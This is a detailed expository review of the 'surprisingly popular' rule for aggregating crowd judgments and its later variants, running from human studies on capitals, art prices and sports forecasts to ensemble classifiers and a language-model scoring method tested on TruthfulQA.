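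In the medical study, 25 dermatologists with an average of 10.5 years' experience judged from pictures whether skin lesions were benign or malignant. Biopsies had already diagnosed all 80 lesions, half of which were malignant. Twelve of the doctors saw 40 benign and 20 malignant lesions, and the other 13 saw 20 benign and 40 malignant. All of them rated their confidence on a six-point scale and predicted their colleagues' opinions on an eleven-point scale. The SP rule did better than the alternatives, but Scientific American's *Hive Mind* reports that the difference was not statistically significant. The magazine attributes this to the respondents all being experts, which left smaller differences in knowledge for the rule to exploit.

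In the last two studies, 20 art professionals, mostly gallery managers, and 20 MIT graduate students with no training in art priced 90 twentieth-century artworks. For each work, they chose one of four price ranges and predicted what percentage of their group would price it above $30,000. Thirty of the 90 works had an asking price above $30,000 (McCoy and Prelec, 2017, *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*).

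Both groups guessed too low. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, while the majority of the panel had only a 10% chance. A low guess is reasonable for someone who doesn't recognize a work, since most art is cheap. But when each of 20 people allows for this separately, a majority vote counts the same common knowledge 20 times. The SP rule lowered the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from 50% to about 25%. This removed the bias, and its verdicts distinguished expensive from cheap works as well as the best individuals in each group did.

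In all four subjects, people expected others to agree with them more than those who disagreed did, as the theory requires:

| Subject | Answer whose vote share people predicted | Prediction by those who chose it | Prediction by those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | True | 73% | 49% |
| General knowledge | True | 59% | 45% |
| Skin lesions | Malignant | 79% | 34% |
| Art, students | Above $30,000 | 46% | 22% |
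| Art, professionals | Above $30,000 | 53% | 14% |

These averages combine easy and difficult questions, so they overstate how much respondents disagreed about any single question. If a lesion looks plainly malignant, most doctors will call it malignant and expect others to do the same. Still, the general knowledge study has the smallest difference, and its predictions are closest to 50%.

### How large the gain was

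Across all 490 items, the SP rule made 21.3% fewer errors than the majority vote (P < 0.0005). On the items with confidence ratings, it made 35.8% fewer errors than the majority vote, 24.2% fewer than votes weighted by confidence (P = 0.011), and 22.2% fewer than choosing the side that was more confident on average. This last difference could be due to chance (P < 0.13). The paper gives the number of these items as 290, but the three studies that collected confidence ratings have only 210 questions in total, the number McCoy and Prelec also use.

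A method can get many answers right without distinguishing one item from another. Someone who called every artwork cheap, for example, would be right on 60 of the 90. Prelec and colleagues therefore also used Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance and would give this person a score of zero. The SP rule had the highest kappa in every study.

The 490 items include only 300 different questions, because three groups answered the same 50 questions about capitals and two groups priced the same 90 artworks. The researchers also chose many of the questions because majorities tend to get them wrong. On an ordinary set of questions, the majority would make fewer mistakes, so the SP rule would have fewer to correct.

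Even with an ideal crowd, a study would need many questions to show a clear difference between the SP rule and majority vote. Prelec and colleagues simulated such crowds by drawing the priors and the coins at random. Individuals were right 75% of the time and majorities 86%, while the SP rule was almost never wrong in large groups. But with 50 questions and 30 respondents, the SP rule did statistically significantly better than majority vote in only 392 of 1,000 simulated studies, and majority vote did significantly better in none.

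McCoy and Prelec later analyzed the same seven studies with a statistical model that estimates the prior and the coins from people's answers and allows for errors in their predictions. It made 27% fewer errors than the majority vote across the 490 items, and its choices did not differ significantly from those of the SP rule. Without the predictions, the model's output was almost the same as the vote share, so the improvement came from the second question rather than the statistics. The model's estimated priors for the capitals correlated moderately (0.48 to 0.55) with the number of search results for each city and state together, which fits the idea that the prior reflects what is widely known.

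The Bayesian cultural consensus model did well in that comparison without using any predictions. It uses many answers from the same people and gives more weight to those who seem competent. Its kappa was about the same as that of the version of McCoy and Prelec's model that also compared respondents across questions, except on one of the studies of capitals. But part of its success came from estimating how inclined each person was to answer "true". When McCoy and Prelec reversed the wording of half the questions in the data, its kappa fell to roughly zero in four of the seven studies, while their own model was hardly affected.

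### What the guarantee assumes

The SP proof uses the same assumptions as the proof for the truth serum, including that respondents share a prior and know exactly how votes would split in each possible world. McCoy and Prelec acknowledge that people neither know these quantities exactly nor agree on them. In medicine, for instance, a specialist may know how rare a disease is when others do not.

The rule can still work if respondents skip the weighted average and just predict the vote in the world they think is real. In the Philadelphia example, yes-voters would then predict 90% and no-voters 65%, for an average of 81%, and "no" would still be surprisingly popular. Others may find the task too difficult and answer 50%, which pulls the result toward the majority verdict. In the example, the rule would still pick the right answer until just over half of the crowd did this. Aurélien Baillon,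 an economist at Erasmus University Rotterdam, told MIT News that if nobody knows anything about what others think and the predictions come out at 50/50, the rule is a majority vote.

Mistaken predictions are more dangerous to the rule when they all lean the same way. Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *Why is the surprisingly popular answer correct?*, imagines a news story that mocks a beauty queen for saying that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Readers don't change their own minds, but each assumes that other, more gullible people will now believe her. Everyone's prediction of Canberra's vote share rises while its actual share stays the same, so the right answer may no longer be surprisingly popular.

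The rule also cannot find a truth for which the crowd has no evidence. Armstrong points out that if the Australian government secretly moved the capital to Melbourne, the move would not change how many people believe the capital is Melbourne. Prelec and colleagues claim only that the rule finds the best answer given the available evidence, and they suggest wording questions to reflect this: "Given current evidence, is it more likely or not that...?" They also warn that on controversial subjects, people might submit low predictions for the answer they want to win. They suggest paying respondents by the Bayesian truth serum to discourage this.

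### Minorities that are wrong together

Soon after the paper appeared, a reader of Armstrong's post asked how the rule would handle the question "Does homeopathy cure cancer?" Believers know that most people disagree with them, but the majority may not know how many believers there are. Suppose 10% of people say yes and correctly predict that 10% will say yes, while everyone else predicts 3%. The average prediction is 3.7%, so "yes" is surprisingly popular.

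Ideal respondents could not produce this result. If belief in homeopathy is equally common whether or not it works, people who know how votes split in each world would all predict 10%, and neither answer would get more votes than predicted. The gap arises because the majority doesn't know how common the belief is, and it has nothing to do with cancer. Armstrong replied that a conspiracy theory won't be surprisingly popular if most people know about its followers. That is true, but the majority then has to know how large a mistaken minority is, and people often have little idea how common fringe beliefs are. Another reader concluded that the method may work for honest mistakes but not for tribalism.

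*Surprising Popularity*, a blog post from the week of the paper's publication, raised a related objection about incentives. People who earn money for predicting opinion correctly have a reason to give the answer they can best coordinate on, even if it is false. If the usual reference books named the wrong city as a capital, someone who knew better would still do well to repeat the error. In a single survey of strangers, looking for the truth may be the easiest way to coordinate, but respondents who can talk to each other or who answer the same question every day have easier ways. The post recommends questioning people separately, at random times and in unfamiliar wording. This would make collusion harder, but it would not help with homeopathy, where believers share an error without coordinating.

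Prelec accepted that minorities can be badly wrong. In an interview with Scientific American, he defended the rule by saying that many subjects have a hierarchy of knowledge, in which people who know more can usually tell what people who know less will think. But no one can determine from the votes and predictions whether a subject has such a hierarchy. If 10% of people knew an obscure fact and predicted that 10% would know it, while everyone else predicted 3%, the figures would be the same as for homeopathy, and the rule would side with the minority in both cases.

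## Since 2017: tests with human crowds and the repairs they prompted

Every question in the 2017 studies already had an answer, whether in an atlas, a biopsy report or a gallery's price list. A method that also worked for future events would be more useful, so two groups of psychologists tried the SP rule on sports results and elections. Compared with a majority vote, it did about as well or worse with most crowds, and slightly better with people who had shown that they knew the subject. Other researchers kept the second question but changed how they used the answers.

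### Football, elections and basketball

Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018), in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, covered all 256 games of the US National Football League's 2017–18 regular season. Each week they paid 100 new participants from Mechanical Turk a dollar each to pick the winners, rate their confidence and estimate what percentage of the others would agree. The rule did poorly with the full crowd. After seeing how accurate each group was, the researchers focused on the 12 to 33 people a week who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable", because their accuracy came closest to that of media experts. They called the analysis exploratory.

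*Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games* originally reported that the SP rule had picked 174 winners, slightly more than the 172.5 picked by a majority vote of the same people (a tie counts as half). But a coding error had given the analysis the wrong predictions and confidence ratings. The paper's corrigendum lowered the SP rule's total to 170, slightly below the majority vote's. A majority vote of 94 media experts also scored 172.5.

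The SP rule often departed from the majority, but it helped about as often as it hurt. By the corrected counts, it was right in 41 games where the majority was wrong or tied, and wrong in 39 games where the majority was right.

Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, ran three further studies and registered their plans in advance. They measured participants' expertise with a knowledge quiz instead of relying on self-ratings. In the first study, 121 to 161 psychology students predicted football games each week. In the second, 309 people from Mechanical Turk predicted races in the 2018 US midterm elections five days before the vote, with 63 to 76 predictions per race. In the third, 111 people, recruited mostly from online forums about basketball and sports betting, predicted professional basketball games.

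| Crowd | Events | Majority vote | Confidence-weighted vote | SP rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, all | 216 football games | 53.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% |
| Students, top fifth on the quiz | 216 football games | 59.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| Mechanical Turk, all | 110 election races | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| Mechanical Turk, self-rated experts | 110 election races | 77.3% | 76.4% | 71.8% |
| Mechanical Turk, perfect quiz score | 110 election races | 79.6% | 80.0% | 82.7% |
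| Basketball followers | 465 basketball games | 65.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% |

The SP rule narrowly came first in all three studies when the crowd had proved its knowledge. Across the three best-informed crowds, the rule was right on 534 of 791 events and the majority on 521.5. The rule therefore made 4.6% fewer errors, compared with 21.3% fewer in the 2017 studies. The forecasting website FiveThirtyEight, which used statistical models, beat the rule every time.

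The 32 self-rated experts on elections did worse than the full crowd under every method, and worst of all under the SP rule. This is a reason for caution about the football study by Lee and colleagues, who had chosen their experts in the same way. Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. They had also planned to analyze the basketball experts separately, but treated the whole crowd as expert because too few of those experts made predictions each week.

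### Why forecasts are harder than facts

The SP rule can predict a football upset only if some respondents had good reason to expect it. The favorite may have been the right choice on all the evidence available before the game and lost through an injury or a lucky bounce. In that case, no way of combining the picks could have corrected the mistake. The Pennsylvania question is different because some people know that Philadelphia isn't the capital, even when most say it is.

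The gap between the actual and expected vote also differs in size. Lee and colleagues illustrate the rule with the 2017 data on the claim that Seattle is the capital of Washington. The claim got 68% of the vote against an expected 89%, a gap of 21 percentage points. Many of those who rejected it expected fewer than one person in ten to agree with them, so they apparently knew both the capital (Olympia) and the usual mistake. In a game between the Cleveland Browns and the Pittsburgh Steelers, 22% picked the Browns and the expected share was 20%, so the rule selected the Browns, who lost. The group of self-rated experts averaged 18 people, and in a group that size, two percentage points is less than half of one person's vote.

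Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of fans pick the favorite before games it will win and 76% before games it will lose. A respondent who knew these percentages would predict a share between them, so the prediction would differ from the actual share among fans by at most four points. With 18 respondents, chance typically moves the vote share by about nine points in either direction, so the rule's answer would depend mostly on who happened to take the survey that week.

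The predictions in the football study were also rough. The correlation between the agreement people expected and the agreement they got was about 0.3 for most levels of self-rated knowledge, and 0.16 for people who said they knew nothing about the sport.

### Shared evidence in every estimate

People usually combine numerical estimates, such as guesses at the price of a basket of groceries, by averaging them. The average has the same fault as the majority vote on art prices, because it counts shared evidence once for every person who has it. *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) introduced a correction called *pivoting*. Respondents give their own estimates and predict the average of everyone else's. The method then moves the average estimate away from the average prediction.

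Take a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. Everyone in a large crowd sees the same ten tosses, six of which are heads, and each person also sees five tosses in private. Nobody has any earlier belief about the coin. Someone who sees two heads in private has seen eight heads in 15 tosses and estimates 53.3%. That person expects other people's private tosses to come up heads 53.3% of the time as well, and so predicts an average estimate of

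(6 + 5 × 0.533) / 15 = 57.8%.

Across the crowd, 30% of the private tosses are heads, so the average estimate is (6 + 5 × 0.30) / 15 = 50%, which is 20 points too high. Adding more people would not fix this, because the same ten shared tosses make up two thirds of the evidence behind every estimate. Pooling the shared tosses with the private tosses of just 100 people would give 510 tosses and an estimate of about 31%. On average, people predict that the average estimate will be (6 + 5 × 0.50) / 15 = 56.7%.

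The average estimate mixes the shared evidence with the truth, and the average prediction mixes the shared evidence with the average estimate in the same proportions. If w is the weight that private evidence gets, the gap between the two averages is w times the error in the average estimate. Here w is one third, so the 20-point error produces a gap of 6.7 points. Anyone who knew w could triple the gap and subtract the result from the average estimate of 50% to get the true value, 30%.

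The person combining the estimates seldom knows w. If only a fraction p of the crowd has any private evidence, the gap shrinks further, to p × w times the error. Palley and Soll's *minimal pivot* makes no attempt to estimate p or w and subtracts the gap once, which gives 43.3% in the example. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, argues for subtracting it twice:

minimal pivot = 2 × average estimate − average prediction

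neutral pivot = 3 × average estimate − 2 × average prediction.

The neutral pivot gives 36.7% in the example. One can subtract the gap at most twice without risking a worse result than the plain average. Subtracting it k times leaves 1 − k × p × w of the original error. Since p × w lies between zero and one, this remainder lies between −1 and +1 when k is 2, so the estimate may overshoot the truth but ends up no farther from it than before. With a larger k, it could end up farther away. The guarantee applies to large crowds in which each person's private evidence is independent of everyone else's.

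Rilling tested the formulas on twelve existing data sets, five of which are shown in the table. The table gives the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical size of a mistake that counts large ones more heavily. The last column shows the error for the best possible multiple of the gap, chosen using the true answers.

| Task | Average | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot | Best multiple in hindsight |
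|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in pictured food | 419.3 | 399.1 | 381.9 | 352.6 |
| Grocery prices | 8.90 | 8.32 | 7.79 | 6.14 |
| Biased coins, private tosses for everyone | 7.53 | 5.34 | 5.29 | 4.98 |
| Basketball, early tournament round | 0.434 | 0.431 | 0.431 | 0.431 |
| Science statements, hardest level | 0.460 | 0.440 | 0.422 | 0.393 |

The neutral pivot beat the plain average on all twelve and was the best method on eight. The best multiple in hindsight was above two for nine of them and above five for six, so even the more aggressive formula usually corrects too little. For the calorie estimates, though, even the ideal multiple would have reduced the error by only 16%, so most of the error did not come from shared evidence that respondents could recognize as shared. For basketball, no multiple would have made a noticeable difference, which matches the earlier results for sports.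 The neutral pivot did badly in crowds of about five people, because doubling the gap also doubles the chance errors in it.

Real respondents also hold beliefs that the formulas leave out. Palley and Soll report in a supplement to their paper that both the estimates and the predictions in the coin experiment leaned toward 50%, probably because some participants assumed that coins are fair. Minimal pivoting helped most for coins that were close to fair and least for coins that nearly always landed the same way.

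Rilling's comparison also included the *surprising overshoot*, a method Peker published in 2023 that doesn't require choosing a multiple. In the coin example, a person's prediction exceeds the crowd's actual average exactly when that person's own estimate exceeds the truth, because both comparisons mix in the same shared evidence. If 70% of the predictions are too high, then 70% of the estimates are too high, and the method returns the estimate that 70% of the crowd exceeds. It was the most accurate method on the four data sets where the neutral pivot was not. But it can't return a value outside the range of the estimates. Nobody who saw six heads in the ten shared tosses could estimate less than 40%, even with no heads in their private tosses, so the method can't reach a true value of 30%.

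### Unknown experts

Pivoting corrects the crowd's average but treats all its members alike. If a crowd contains a few experts, their estimates should get more weight, but a single question provides no track record to identify them. In *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020) try to identify them by asking each respondent to state the probability that a claim is true and predict the average probability that the others will state. They weight each respondent's probability by the absolute difference between these two numbers, divided by the sum of the differences for the whole crowd.

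The method, *meta-probability weighting*, relies on private evidence moving people's own beliefs further than their expectations of others' beliefs. Someone with no private evidence believes what common knowledge suggests and expects others to believe the same on average, so the difference between their belief and their expectation is zero. Someone with strong private evidence moves well away from that common belief, but knows that most other people have not seen that evidence.

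In the Philadelphia example, yes-voters gave a probability of 76.4% that it is the capital, and would expect the crowd's average probability to be 70.6%. No-voters gave 40% and would expect 67.3%. A no-voter therefore gets a weight of 27.3, almost five times a yes-voter's 5.8. Weighting lowers the crowd's average probability from 63.6% to 50.3%, which is almost enough to correct the error, but "yes" still wins narrowly. The minimal and neutral pivots give 57.9% and 52.1%. Martinie and colleagues claim only that experts will have more weight than novices in expectation, not that their method improves on the average for every question.

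They tested it on 500 true-or-false science statements adapted from American school worksheets, in five levels of difficulty from first grade to twelfth. They recruited 500 people on Mechanical Turk and excluded 41 who admitted to cheating. Each of the remaining 459 judged 100 statements. The score was 100 minus 100 times the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so someone who always answered 50% would get 75.

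The researchers also *extremised* the combined probabilities, pushing them toward 0 or 100% because averages tend to be too close to 50%. With the setting they used, 70% becomes 89%. When all the methods were extremised this way, meta-probability weighting scored 6.2 points more than the plain average and 3.4 more than minimal pivot. Its lead over the average was not significant on the easiest statements and was about nine points on the hardest, where a crowd is more likely to contain both experts and novices. Meta-probability weighting still led when the researchers tuned the extremising separately for the competing methods but not for their own.

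The methods did not differ significantly on Palley and Soll's forecasts of college basketball games. Martinie and colleagues suggest that this crowd may not have contained any experts. Their method gives more weight to people whose own view is far from the view they expect others to hold, but when nobody has special knowledge of the subject, a large gap shows only that a person's view is eccentric.

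Confidently held eccentric views are worse. Suppose the 10% of people who believe that homeopathy cures cancer give it a probability of 95% and expect the average to be 10%. Everyone else gives it 2% and expects an average of 5%. The believers' weights are 28 times as large as the others', and the weighted average comes to 73%. The formula does not distinguish between people who moved away from the common view because of evidence and those who did so for some other reason.

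*Hidden Experts in the Crowd* (2022) changes the SP rule itself in a similar way. Its modified rule uses degrees of confidence instead of votes, and compares the crowd's average probability with the average that people predicted. In the Philadelphia example, the average probability for "yes" is 63.6%, below the average prediction of 69.4%, so the rule chooses "no". The weighted average narrowly fails on this example, but the modified rule succeeds because it needs only the direction of the gap. On a set of 500 problems, it was more accurate than the original SP rule, and people who were right more often on similar problems had more influence on its decisions.

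### When beliefs about beliefs are enough

The repairs so far rely on particular assumptions about how evidence reaches the crowd. In *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021) ask how little one can assume and still be certain of finding the truth in an unlimited crowd. They show that everyone's probabilities and some respondents' expectations of the crowd's average probability are enough, without asking what people think others think about others.

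The argument takes only a few lines for a question with two answers. Let a be the crowd's average probability for "yes" in a world where Philadelphia is the capital, and b the average in a world where it is not. The respondents know a and b, but the person running the survey does not. Each respondent's expectation of the average is a mixture of a and b, weighted by that respondent's own probabilities. One yes-voter and one no-voter therefore supply two equations:

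0.764a + 0.236b = 0.706

0.40a + 0.60b = 0.673.

The solution is a = 0.727 and b = 0.636. The crowd's actual average is 0.636, which equals b, so the respondents must be in the world where Philadelphia is not the capital. Questions with more possible answers need more equations, and therefore more respondents with different beliefs, one for each possible world.

The method needs the average belief to differ between the worlds, so that the actual average identifies one of them. It also needs respondents who disagree, because if they all held the same beliefs, their equations would all be the same. It does not need the truth to raise anyone's confidence in it.

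It also depends heavily on the accuracy of a few expectations. If the no-voter had expected an average of 71% instead of 67.3%, the equations would give a = 0.703 and b = 0.714. The actual average would then be closer to a, and the method would choose "yes". The modified SP rule would not make this mistake, because an expectation that is too high only widens the gap it relies on. The theorem shows how much information the second question can carry, but ordinary people often misjudge each other by more than four points, so a cruder rule may be safer for surveying them.

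### Noisy predictions, rankings and open questions

McCoy and Prelec's statistical model treats each prediction as a rough measurement of what an ideal respondent would have said, so one careless prediction counts as noise instead of shifting an average. The model computes the votes and predictions that many possible combinations of priors and pairs of coins would produce, and gives more weight to the combinations that come close to what people reported. With several questions, it can also estimate which respondents are more reliable. On the 2017 data, however, its choices did not differ significantly from those of the plain SP rule.

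The SP rule is hard to apply to rankings, such as cities in order of population, because respondents would have to predict how common every possible ranking will be. Four cities have 24 possible orders, and ten have more than 3.6 million. Hosseini and colleagues instead asked respondents to give their own top choice or ranking, and to predict only the top choice or ranking that others would favor. Of the six combinations of questions they tested, those with even a little information about predictions helped them recover the true order better than classical voting rules did.

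A single predicted ranking contains no percentages, so the rule must estimate the expected shares from how often respondents predict each option. If 30% of people put a city first but only 10% predict that others will, the city is more popular than expected. This loses some detail, since a respondent who expects a narrow win gives the same answer as one who expects a landslide. *SP-Rank* (2026), a public dataset of people's rankings and their predictions of how others will rank the same items, lets researchers compare ways to make up for the loss.

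An open question gives respondents no list of answers, so they cannot assign a percentage to an answer that has not occurred to them. Kong, Li and colleagues (2022) use this limitation in *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior*. They ask respondents for an answer and for a guess at what other people might answer. They assume that people who have thought further about a problem can imagine the answers of those who have thought less, but not the other way round.

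In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In a hypothetical group, 70 people say ten cents and 20 say five. Of the 20, 18 guess that others will say ten cents, while only three of the 70 guess that others will say five. The method ranks the answers so that as many people as possible guess that others will give a lower-ranked answer than their own. With five cents ranked first, 18 people guess a lower-ranked answer and three guess a higher-ranked one, so five cents wins with fewer than a quarter of the votes. On one question in the experiments, the method ranked the right answer first even though only three people gave it and 74 gave the most common answer.

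The method works best on puzzles like this one, where people have to reject the obvious answer to reach the right one, and so know both. The assumption that people with the right answer can predict the wrong one is much weaker for disputes about religion or medicine. Believers in a fringe treatment can easily guess what their doctors would say, while the doctors may not think of the treatment at all, so the belief would appear to be the more sophisticated answer.

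### Conditions for success with people

The human studies suggest three conditions under which a second question recovers the truth from a mistaken majority.

The method works only if some respondents know the answer and more of them know it than the crowd expects. This condition fails most clearly in sports forecasts, but it can also fail with factual questions. If 5% of respondents know the answer to an obscure question but the average prediction for that answer is 10%, the rule will side with the majority. Such overestimates arise easily, because people who have no idea how rare an answer is tend to choose a round number well above zero.

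The people who know the right answer also have to anticipate the error, but only roughly. In the Philadelphia example, 35% vote no, and the yes-voters predict that 84.1% will say yes. The rule chooses "no" as long as the no-voters predict on average that more than 29.5% will say yes, a threshold far below the actual 65%. State capital questions meet this condition easily because the wrong answer is so tempting that people who have learned the right one remember being tempted. People who know a fact but have never noticed that others get it wrong are less useful to the rule.

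Finally, the predictions must be more than projections of people's own views. If everyone predicted that 100% of the others would agree with them, the average prediction for each answer would equal its vote share, and there would be no gap at all. Partial projection can be worse. Suppose that yes-voters and no-voters alike expect 80% of people to agree with them. The average prediction for "yes" is then

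0.65 × 80% + 0.35 × 20% = 59%,

which is less than the 65% who actually say yes. The rule would call "yes" surprisingly popular and confirm the majority's mistake. The Bayesian truth serum needs people to treat their own opinion as some evidence about others, but the SP rule fails if they treat it as nearly all the evidence they have.

The knowledge quizzes of Rutchick and colleagues are a practical way to make the first two conditions more likely, because people who know a subject also tend to know its common mistakes. But a quiz needs an answer key for related questions, and the SP rule was appealing partly because it did not need one. A quiz also would not guarantee the third condition. In the election study, the self-rated experts' individual picks were more accurate than those of people with perfect quiz scores (68.2% against 67.0%), yet the SP rule got 79 races right with the self-rated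 experts and 91 with the quiz experts.

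## 2019 to 2023: calculating the predictions instead of asking for them

A conventional classifier cannot answer the second question, which is how many other classifiers will give the same answer. A spam filter, for example, only labels an email "spam" or "not spam". The first researchers to apply the surprisingly popular rule to machines therefore had to calculate the meta-predictions, which they did by training extra models. Later work used a probability taken from a single language model.

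### Extra models in place of a second question

Engineers often train several classifiers for one task and take a majority vote, an arrangement called an *ensemble*. In *Machine Truth Serum*, Luo and Liu (2019) proposed a way to overrule the majority when a minority is right.

They train the classifiers as usual and run them all on the training examples. For each classifier and example, they record what fraction of the other classifiers gave the same output. They then train *regressors*, models that output a number, to estimate this fraction from the example's features, such as how often certain words occur in an email. Each classifier gets one regressor for emails it labels "spam" and another for those it labels "not spam", since a person's meta-prediction also depends on their own vote. For a new email, the regressors' estimates serve as the meta-predictions, and the SP rule works as it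 does with people.

*Machine truth serum* (Luo and Liu, 2022), a longer journal version, includes the example of a handwritten zero. Of 15 classifiers, seven labelled it 8 and six labelled it 0. The regressors had predicted vote shares of 41.3% for 8 and 28.3% for 0. The actual share for 0 was 11.7 percentage points above its prediction, compared with 5.4 points for 8, so the method correctly chose 0.

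Luo and Liu also tried a simpler, *discriminative* method. It trains one more classifier to recognize examples the majority gets wrong, and switches to the most common minority answer on those. It never compares a vote share with a prediction, so it is not really a version of the SP rule. It also needs the correct answers to the training examples to find the majority's mistakes, whereas the regressors learn only from the classifiers' outputs.

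For the tests, Luo and Liu trained five standard kinds of classifier three times each, after deliberately reversing 6%, 8% or 10% of the training labels to make the classifiers mediocre. The 2019 paper used twelve datasets and the journal version nine:

| Dataset | Test examples | Majority vote | With regressors | Discriminative method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 284 | 93.0% | 95.4% | 94.0% |
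| Movie reviews | 400 | 80.3% | 82.0% | 81.8% |
| Spam emails | 2,300 | 73.6% | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| Australian credit | 345 | 81.7% | 84.1% | 82.9% |
| German credit | 500 | 76.0% | 77.2% | 76.2% |
| Waveforms | 2,500 | 85.0% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| Satellite images | 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.1% | 86.8% |
| Handwritten digits, scanned | 1,797 | 97.5% | 97.7% | 97.6% |
| Handwritten digits, pen tablet | 3,498 | 95.1% | 95.5% | 95.5% |

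Across all nine datasets, the version with regressors got 118 more of the 13,624 test examples right than the majority vote, making 6.8% fewer errors. The spam emails account for 52 of the 118. The method also outperformed stacking, an older technique that trains a final model on the classifiers' outputs, on seven of the nine datasets, though the overall difference fell just short of statistical significance.

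Nearly all the improvement came from close votes. On the spam emails, the classifiers split 8 to 7 or 9 to 6 in 149 cases, and the majority was right in only 42 of them. The regressors raised this to 90 and the discriminative method to 112. Reversing every close verdict would have given 107 right answers, more than the regressors did. On the movie reviews, reversing would have beaten both methods, with 26 right out of 37 compared with 16. The regressors therefore missed much of the possible gain on the two datasets where close majorities were least reliable. But nobody could have known to reverse those verdicts without an answer key, and reversing would have lowered accuracy on the other three datasets with two labels.

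### Why the regressors must be imprecise

If the regressors were perfect, the method would not work at all. Suppose nine of 15 classifiers label an email "spam". Each of the nine has eight "spam" votes among the other 14 classifiers, and each of the remaining six has nine. The average of these exact figures is

(9 × 8/14 + 6 × 9/14) / 15 = 60%,

which is the same as the actual vote share. Luo and Liu prove that this always happens, so any gap between votes and predictions comes from the regressors' errors.

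These errors can still be useful. A regressor learns from many examples, so its estimate for a new email reflects how the classifiers voted on similar ones. "Spam" is then surprisingly popular if it gets more votes than is usual for such emails. If the classifiers can partly separate real spam from the other emails in that group and the regressor can't, the regressor's estimate will fall between the usual vote for real spam and the usual vote for the others. Under the theory, a human prediction should fall there too. But the regressors and the classifiers use the same features, so there is no obvious reason for the classifiers to separate them better.

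Luo and Liu's supporting proof, adapted from Prelec and colleagues, assumes that the classifiers' outputs are independent once the true label is fixed. Classifiers trained on the same examples are unlikely to meet that condition. Better evidence for the method comes from the spam emails, where it recovered more right answers when the gap was large.

The idea stayed in use for ordinary classifiers. *A New Ensemble Strategy Based on Surprisingly Popular Algorithm* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) combined it with the classifiers' confidence in their outputs.

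### "Surprisingly likely" answers

In 2023, Goel adapted the idea to a single language model, without a panel of classifiers or extra training. He started from the peer truth serum, a payment method that Goran Radanovic, Boi Faltings and Radu Jurca published in 2016. People report only their own answers, and the method uses reports on similar questions to estimate how common each answer should be.

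In Goel's example, people measure air pollution at many places, and nobody can check their reports. The peer truth serum pays someone whose report matches another person's report from the same place, and divides the payment by how common that report is elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of reports from other places are "high" and 60% are "low". Someone who has measured "high" thinks there is a 30% chance that the other person will report "high" and a 50% chance of "low". If all matches paid the same, this person would earn more on average by falsely reporting "low". Under the peer truth serum, reporting "high" earns 0.3/0.1 = 3 on average, while reporting "low" earns 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

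Goel treats the text on which a language model was trained as a crowd. Each passage in which an answer follows a question counts as one report. He scores an answer by

probability of the answer after the question / probability of the answer after a lone question mark.

The numerator corresponds to how often the answer follows this question, and the denominator to how often it follows questions in general. Goel calls the answer with the highest ratio "surprisingly likely". He acknowledges that the theory does not apply directly to pre-trained models, which, unlike paid respondents, have no reward to maximize.

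He illustrates the ratio with the question of which Dutch city has the headquarters of the government. The answer is The Hague, but a model may favor Amsterdam because it is a bigger and more famous city. Asked only "Which city?", a model would be unlikely to produce The Hague, so dividing by that low probability compensates for its obscurity. With invented numbers:

| Answer | Probability after the question | Probability after a lone question mark | Ratio |
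|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0.50 | 0.010 | 50 |
| The Hague | 0.30 | 0.001 | 300 |
| Delft | 0.01 | 0.00002 | 500 |

The Hague beats Amsterdam, as intended. But Delft, which the model considers very unlikely, beats both because its name is so rare. Goel suggests that a minimum probability might help with errors of this kind, although someone would have to choose the threshold.

The logarithm of the ratio is a standard quantity in computational linguistics called *pointwise mutual information*. It measures how much more often two pieces of text occur together than they would by chance:

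log [P(answer | question) / P(answer)] = log [P(answer and question) / (P(answer) × P(question))].

Goel's version applies this to text that follows a question mark. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, had already used almost the same ratio to solve a different problem, one that involves no misconception. They asked what someone should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option they offered was "whirlpool bath". A language model puts much of its probability on "bathtub", which is not on the list, and leaves little for the rarer "whirlpool bath". Dividing each option's probability by how common the phrase is corrects for this.

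### The tests on TruthfulQA

Goel's main test used 817 questions from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), designed to measure how often language models repeat popular misconceptions found in their training text. The largest GPT-3 model, for instance, answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. The best model Lin and colleagues tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. When they changed one to three words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones, so the form of the questions probably didn't cause the larger models' worse results.

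Each question comes with a list of true and false answers. Goel used four GPT-2 models and three LLaMA-2 models to calculate the probability of every answer, then counted how often each method chose a true one. All seven models were *base models*, trained to predict text but not yet trained to behave as assistants.

| Model | Most probable answer | Most probable after adjusting for length | Highest ratio |
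|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 42% | 40% | 51% |
| GPT-2, largest | 36% | 36% | 52% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 34% | 54% | 58% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 43% | 55% | 59% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 37% | 51% | 58% |

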